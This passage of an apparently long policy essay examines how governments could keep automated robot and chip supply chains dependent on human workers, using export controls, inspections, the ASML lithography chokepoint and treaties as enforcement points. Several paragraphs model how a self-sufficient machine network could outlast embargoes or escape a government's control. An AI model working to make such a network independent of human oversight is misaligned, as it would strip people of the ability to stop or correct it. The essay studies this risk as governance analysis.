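If the network could last two years without people, two of these routes would be fast enough, so inspectors would concentrate on the machine-tool plant and the outside factory. An order for gear-grinding equipment at the machine-tool plant would justify a visit, even if the plant was obeying every rule about its own robots. Like the IAEA's analysts, the inspectors wouldn't need to know whether anyone intended to make the network self-sufficient.

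Inspectors enforcing a limit on the whole network would have even more discretion than the IAEA, and companies would have better grounds to complain about it. Physicists have known for decades how to make a nuclear bomb, so analysts can list the main routes with some confidence. But nobody has built a self-sufficient network, and an AI might find a route that no inspector had thought of. A company could lose a large contract because an official guessed that its AI could learn to grind gears in 18 months instead of three years.

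The comparison is weakest for materials. Every nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which have few civilian uses and leave traces that a laboratory can detect. Robots are made of thousands of ordinary parts, and the bearings in a robot's elbow may be the same as those in a washing machine. Testing a swab from a factory floor can't show whether the machines there could keep running without people. There is also no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, because no number of bearings makes a network self-sufficient.

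Nuclear safeguards also operate on a different scale. The IAEA applies them at about 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide, while the F-35 fighter jet alone has more suppliers than American officials have been able to trace. A government is also answerable for all the nuclear material in its country, but nobody has that role for robots unless a law creates it.

Inspectors could try to simplify the problem by tracking only the few items that are hardest to replace. Advanced chips and high-precision reducers might be the closest equivalent to the fissile material in a nuclear weapon, because few factories can make them and a sudden increase in orders would stand out. However, a nuclear weapon can't work without fissile material, and an engineer might well design a robot arm that needs no precision reducer. Inspectors would have to update their list whenever that happened, and until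 they did, they would be tracking parts the network no longer needed.

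## What happens when the supply chain crosses borders?

A network could run without people even if no country contained more than a third of it. Each government would see an industry that needed imports to survive, and might wrongly conclude that it also needed people.

### Three countries with no workers

Suppose country A mines ore and makes magnets, country B makes chips, and country C builds robots that do the repairs in all three. Machines do all the work, including running the power stations. The table shows invented production figures for one year.

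| Product | Yearly output | Used in A | Used in B | Used in C | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets, from A | 10,000 kg | 500 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Chips, from B | 20,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 | 4,000 |
| Robots, from C | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 |

The three countries together use up 80 per cent of each product, so the network has an eigenvalue of 0.8 and can supply itself with a surplus left over. But none of them could last long alone. A imports every chip and robot it uses, and if trade stopped, its mines would run only until the robots wore out. Even if A and B combined their records, they would find an industry that couldn't build a robot.

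A country can become part of a self-sufficient network without any change inside its own borders. Suppose that until last year, B's chip plant employed 400 technicians, the last workers in the network. When machines took over their jobs, the whole network became self-sufficient, including A and C. A's customs officers would have seen the same 2,000 chips arrive from the same plant, so A's regulator might reasonably still assume that people somewhere make the imported chips and robots.

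Country D is the reverse case. It imports nothing, so closing its borders would not affect its industry, but that industry would stop without its 5 million miners, drivers and machinists. Trade figures would make D look far more independent than A, although D needs millions of workers and A needs none. Governments collect much better figures on dependence on other countries than on dependence on human workers.

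### What one government can reach

A's regulator can inspect the mines and magnet plants, order companies to keep people in certain jobs, and shut plants that disobey. She can also set conditions at the border. For example, she could turn away robots from C unless the maker certified that people helped build them, or block magnet exports unless the buyer accepted the same rule. Companies based in A would have to obey her in their foreign factories too, as far as local law allowed. But she can't enter B's chip plant without permission.

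An exporting country can also limit totals by counting its exports. A US licensing condition in the Federal Register limits shipments of certain advanced chips to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the United States. C could cap its robot exports in the same way, but it could not control what the robots did after they arrived.

Some governments attach conditions to their technology that still apply abroad. The best-developed example is the US foreign direct product rule, set out in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* by BIS, which runs US export controls. The rule covers goods made entirely outside the United States if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also covers goods from a foreign plant if the plant, or equipment essential to it, is itself such a product. An exporter may then need an American licence, depending on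 the goods and who will receive them.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended the rule one step further down the supply chain. Suppose a Malaysian plant tests chips on a machine designed with controlled American technology, and a company in Singapore puts one of those chips into a chip-making machine. The extended rule can also cover the chip-making machine if it is a listed type and is going to a restricted Chinese plant. The Singaporean company could then need a US licence without having dealt with an American supplier.

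Under the rule, exporters can presume that any chip was made with at least one American tool, which saves them the huge job of tracing every chip back to the equipment that made it. BIS based this presumption on its finding, drawn partly from supply-chain data, that American tools are very common in chip plants. A single chip in a machine is therefore enough to raise a "red flag". According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the rule now covers virtually every piece of chip-making equipment in the world.

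Any capable robot contains chips, so a law about robots could use the same shortcut to claim authority over nearly all of them. But the shortcut only helps establish where parts came from. A presumption that people helped make every part would be correct today and would become wrong once a part was made without their help, which is when a regulator would need to know.

Export law has already dealt with repair and with companies that split up to stay below a threshold, two other problems that a robot regulator would face. On repair, the foreign direct product rule for supercomputers in China covers goods used to build, maintain, repair or overhaul them. On splitting, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies, among others, more than a set amount of remote computing power. The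 limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that separate sites count together if a network lets them work as a single pool. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre may need permission from Washington if it changes how it uses them. A robot law would need something similar, because imported warehouse robots could switch from moving boxes to repairing other robots years after the sale.

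### China's rules on rare earths

China adopted the American method in October 2025. Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) describes the new rules as China's first extraterritorial export controls and says they include Chinese versions of the American foreign direct product rule and the American rule on foreign goods with small amounts of American content.

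Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, including those in many robot motors. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require foreign companies to get a licence from China's Ministry of Commerce to ship certain foreign-made magnets and chipmaking materials from one foreign country to another. The notice's Chinese text set the threshold at 0.1 per cent of the product's value, so a $1,000 product would need a licence if it contained $1 worth of the listed Chinese materials. The notice also covered listed goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if they contained nothing from China.

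A companion measure, MOFCOM's Notice No. 62, controlled know-how by requiring a licence to export technology for assembling, adjusting, maintaining, repairing or upgrading rare-earth production lines. This is especially relevant to self-sufficiency because a network that owned a magnet plant but couldn't repair it would still depend on whoever could. The notice applied to know-how leaving China, regardless of whether a Chinese engineer or a Chinese AI system supplied it.

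China handled tracing differently from the United States. A foreign exporter would have to give its customer a "compliance statement" with the goods, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. If each company passed one on, information about the Chinese content could travel through several tiers of suppliers without any official mapping the whole chain. But one careless or dishonest company could interrupt the flow of information, and even an honest one might not know whether it was over the 0.1 per cent threshold.

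A similar statement could record whether each stage still needed people, but no laboratory test of the magnet could confirm it.

### How controls became bargaining chips

President Trump responded to China's October rules by threatening a 100 per cent import duty on Chinese goods and a complete ban on critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). He and President Xi then met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. On 7 November 2025, China suspended six of its October measures, including Notices 61 and 62, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

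In exchange, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign firms they own. The rule adds together the stakes of blacklisted owners, so a firm owned 30 per cent by one and 20 per cent by another meets the 50 per cent threshold and faces restrictions too, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026).

Both suspensions were still in force at the end of November 2026, but they had been extended only until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the Chinese extension, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports the American one. The October package did not cover China's earlier licensing requirements for rare earths. In the last week of November, Washington announced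 plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, and China reserved the right to respond.

China and the United States have each restricted exports that the other finds hard to replace. In December 2024, China restricted exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States. This was widely seen as retaliation for tighter American controls on chip technology, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, China restricted exports of seven rare earths after Trump announced new tariffs.

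A law meant to keep robot networks dependent on people could provoke the same response. If A refused to sell magnets unless B put technicians back in its chip plant, B could refuse to sell chips to A. A might then drop the rule in return for lower tariffs, as the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule to get rare earths. Trade negotiators would have little reason to treat a safety rule differently from any other restriction their industries disliked.

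A threat to supply also encourages companies to prepare for the next one. Tom's Hardware notes that the year-long suspension gave them time to stockpile parts and find other sources. Both would let a network run longer if one of the three countries tried to stop it.

### Would industry move to the most permissive country?

Binder doubts that regulation could stop full automation, even if it slowed it down. If one US state banned the robots, he argues, companies would build in the next state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both gave it up, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing it. Countries would always be tempted to allow the robots, because doing so would make them vastly richer within a few years.

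He expects military power to follow. An automated economy could make weapons without workers and use them with ever fewer soldiers, so a country with a small population could outgun a much larger one. If automated economies double every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival.

The argument is strongest for large rivals. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one adopts a limit that lengthens its doubling time from one year to 20 months. After five years, its output has grown 8-fold and its rival's 32-fold, so the rival produces four times as much. Few governments would accept this to reduce a risk that their rival was ignoring.

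It is weaker for small countries. If a permissive country began with 1 per cent of the regulated countries' output, and the growth rates were the same as before, it would need almost 17 years to catch up. Foreign investment could shorten that a great deal, but the regulated countries would at least have time to notice. If the regulated countries had stopped growing, catching up would take less than seven years.

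Whether companies leave also depends on how much the limit costs them. Binder has in mind a government that keeps robots out. A rule that reserved one inexpensive step for people would give companies much less reason to leave, but a network could usually replace such a step quickly.

Binder's argument also assumes that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere". This may be true in the long run, since many countries have enough raw materials. But a country starting from scratch would have to buy its first robots, machine tools and chips, and some of these have very few sellers.

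### Lithography as a point of enforcement

The clearest case is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These use very short-wavelength light to print the smallest patterns on advanced chips. Each machine weighs about 180 tons, costs around $300 million and takes months to assemble. ASML makes only a few dozen a year and relies on specialised suppliers, including the German company Zeiss for the mirrors.

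A few governments could therefore decide who gets the machines. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, declined to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China. The same governments could require every buyer to admit inspectors and keep people in certain jobs. A permissive country that refused would have to do without the most advanced chips or buy them from plants that had accepted the conditions.

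Sellers would keep some power after delivery, because the machines need expert servicing and spare parts, and might also need software keys that expire. The US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in December 2024 that export controls also cover keys that unlock controlled hardware, so the United States already has legal means to withhold some renewals.

An embargo would still take time to work. Suppose a permissive country has 50 EUV machines when the sellers cut it off, and loses five a year without proper servicing. If its network needs the output of 20 to replace failed chips, it can last six years. If it could develop its own lithography machine in five years, the embargo would slow its growth but not end it.

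A robot network might not need EUV machines. ASML, Nikon and Canon sell older lithography equipment that can make less advanced chips, which may be good enough for a robot's motors and sensors. Losing EUV would affect a network whose AI ran on the newest chips much more than one that had adapted to older ones.

Under the 2024 export rule, BIS generally considers a licence application case by case if an unrestricted foreign product does the same job, since refusing the licence would then achieve little. BIS also reports that China has responded to the controls by funding its own makers of chip equipment. ASML's monopoly has lasted because its machines are so hard for human engineers to copy. But an AI able to run mines, chip plants and robot factories without people might also be able to design a lithography machine, and the export controls would then stop working at about the time they were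 most needed.

A monopoly does not keep people in the network either. If machines took over all the work at ASML and its suppliers, every chip plant in the world would still depend on the Netherlands, but no longer on Dutch workers. Governments could use ASML to enforce a limit elsewhere, but they would need a separate rule to keep people at ASML.

### When countries bring production home

The trade war has given governments good reasons to want shorter supply chains. China supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Western countries are paying companies to restart refining at home. BIS says that China has sought for decades to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers.

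A domestic network would be much easier to inspect. If C built its own magnet and chip plants, its regulator could visit all of them and demand their records instead of relying on foreign certificates, and nobody could retaliate by cutting off supplies. Having all its industry at home would make it easier for a country to keep that industry dependent on people, if it seriously wanted to.

But C would also have a complete network. Before the move, any of the three governments could have stopped the machines by withholding its product, but afterwards only C's could. If C's government lost interest in the limit, or lost control of the machines, A and B would have no gentle way to intervene. If all three countries moved the whole supply chain inside their own borders, there would be three complete networks instead of one, and stopping two of them would leave the third running.

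Moving production from a low-wage country to a high-wage one may also speed up automation, because the company has more reason to replace its workers and it is easier to design a new plant around robots than to refit an old one. A factory that a government subsidised to create jobs could end up supplying the last part that a network needs to run without human workers.

Countries differ in how much of the supply chain they already have. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists industries in which China leads the United States, including industrial and humanoid robots, machine tools, rare earths, most metals, power equipment and older types of chips, and puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months. If the list is right, China would have to add advanced chipmaking to complete its domestic supply chain, while the United States would have to rebuild much of the rest. American chip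 controls may delay China's progress in advanced chipmaking, but they also give it a strong reason to develop its own.

A government could leave one step abroad as a safeguard. C might keep buying chips from B even though it could make its own, so that B could stop the network in an emergency. The arrangement would last only while C trusted B not to use the same power in a tariff dispute, and the events of 2025 suggest that such trust would be hard to maintain.

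### National rules, shared data or a treaty

Separate national rules would be the easiest to adopt, since no country would have to wait for another. They would work reasonably well for D, whose whole industry is within its borders. In the three-country network, each government could truthfully report that its industry needed imports, and none would be responsible for checking whether people were needed to produce them. Assessing countries one at a time, as nuclear inspectors do, could miss the network for the same reason.

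Sharing supplier data would solve that particular problem without requiring the countries to agree on a limit. Suppose each regulator reported, "Nobody works here, though people may work on our imports." Any one of these reports would leave open whether the industry depends on people. But if A, B and C all reported this and bought only from one another, nobody could be working anywhere in the network.

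Each regulator would have to provide the lists of jobs, stocks and replacement times that a coordinator's annual statement contains, because a count of workers wouldn't be enough. Governments would be reluctant to share these lists with a rival, since the lists would also show where an embargo would hurt most. The countries might give the data to a neutral body that published only its conclusions, but they would still have to trust that body with the details.

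A country that sells something essential can demand some of this information without a treaty. The American data-centre rule requires exporters to obtain records of the checks that foreign data centres make on who owns or controls their customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. A seller of lithography machines could demand similar information about automation. But buyers would see this as a request from a competitor, and might look for another supplier or fund one.

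A treaty could combine shared data with a common limit. It would reduce the risk that companies relocate, because they would face the same rules in every member country. Members could also promise not to use safety controls as leverage in trade disputes, although they would be tempted to break that promise.

The treaty could work without every country joining, as long as its members included every supplier of at least one essential input that non-members couldn't replace in time. If A and B joined but C stayed out, A and B could withhold magnets and chips, and C's robot factory would stop when its stocks ran out. If another non-member made both chips and magnets, C could buy from that country instead, and the treaty would lose most of its effect.

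A treaty could treat non-members much as American export law treats other countries. BIS exempts some countries from parts of its chip-equipment rules because they belong to international export-control groups and can control the equipment themselves. It exempts others if they adopt equivalent controls, and exports to some other destinations need a licence. The Vanguard USA reports that under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and blacklisting. A treaty could let non-members buy freely if they admitted inspectors and applied the limit, require licences for the rest, and ban sales to those that helped others evade the limit.

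Refusing to buy from non-members would be harder. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bans members from trading those chemicals with non-members. Members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, and decided that this wasn't feasible. A ban on the products of a network without people would face the same difficulty, since a steel beam from an automated mill looks the same as one from any other mill.

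Penalties alone might not hold such a treaty together for long. If Binder is right about the profits, members would have to share some of them with outsiders, perhaps by offering cheap robots and chips or a guaranteed place in the supply chain. Sharing could cost less than enforcing an embargo against a country whose economy doubled every year.

Members would also need a way to settle disputes about whether someone had broken the rules. The critic of Plan A points to the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure is meant to produce outcomes different from those raw power would dictate. But any tiebreaker that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

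The critic also compares AI agreements with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a launch and each side knows that the other can see it. With AI, the evidence would be more like a panel of argumentative experts agreeing that a launch might have happened. An accusation that another country's network no longer needed people would rest on similarly uncertain evidence. It would therefore be safer to start with penalties that members could easily reverse, such as a delay in servicing machines, than to cut off a whole economy based on an estimate.
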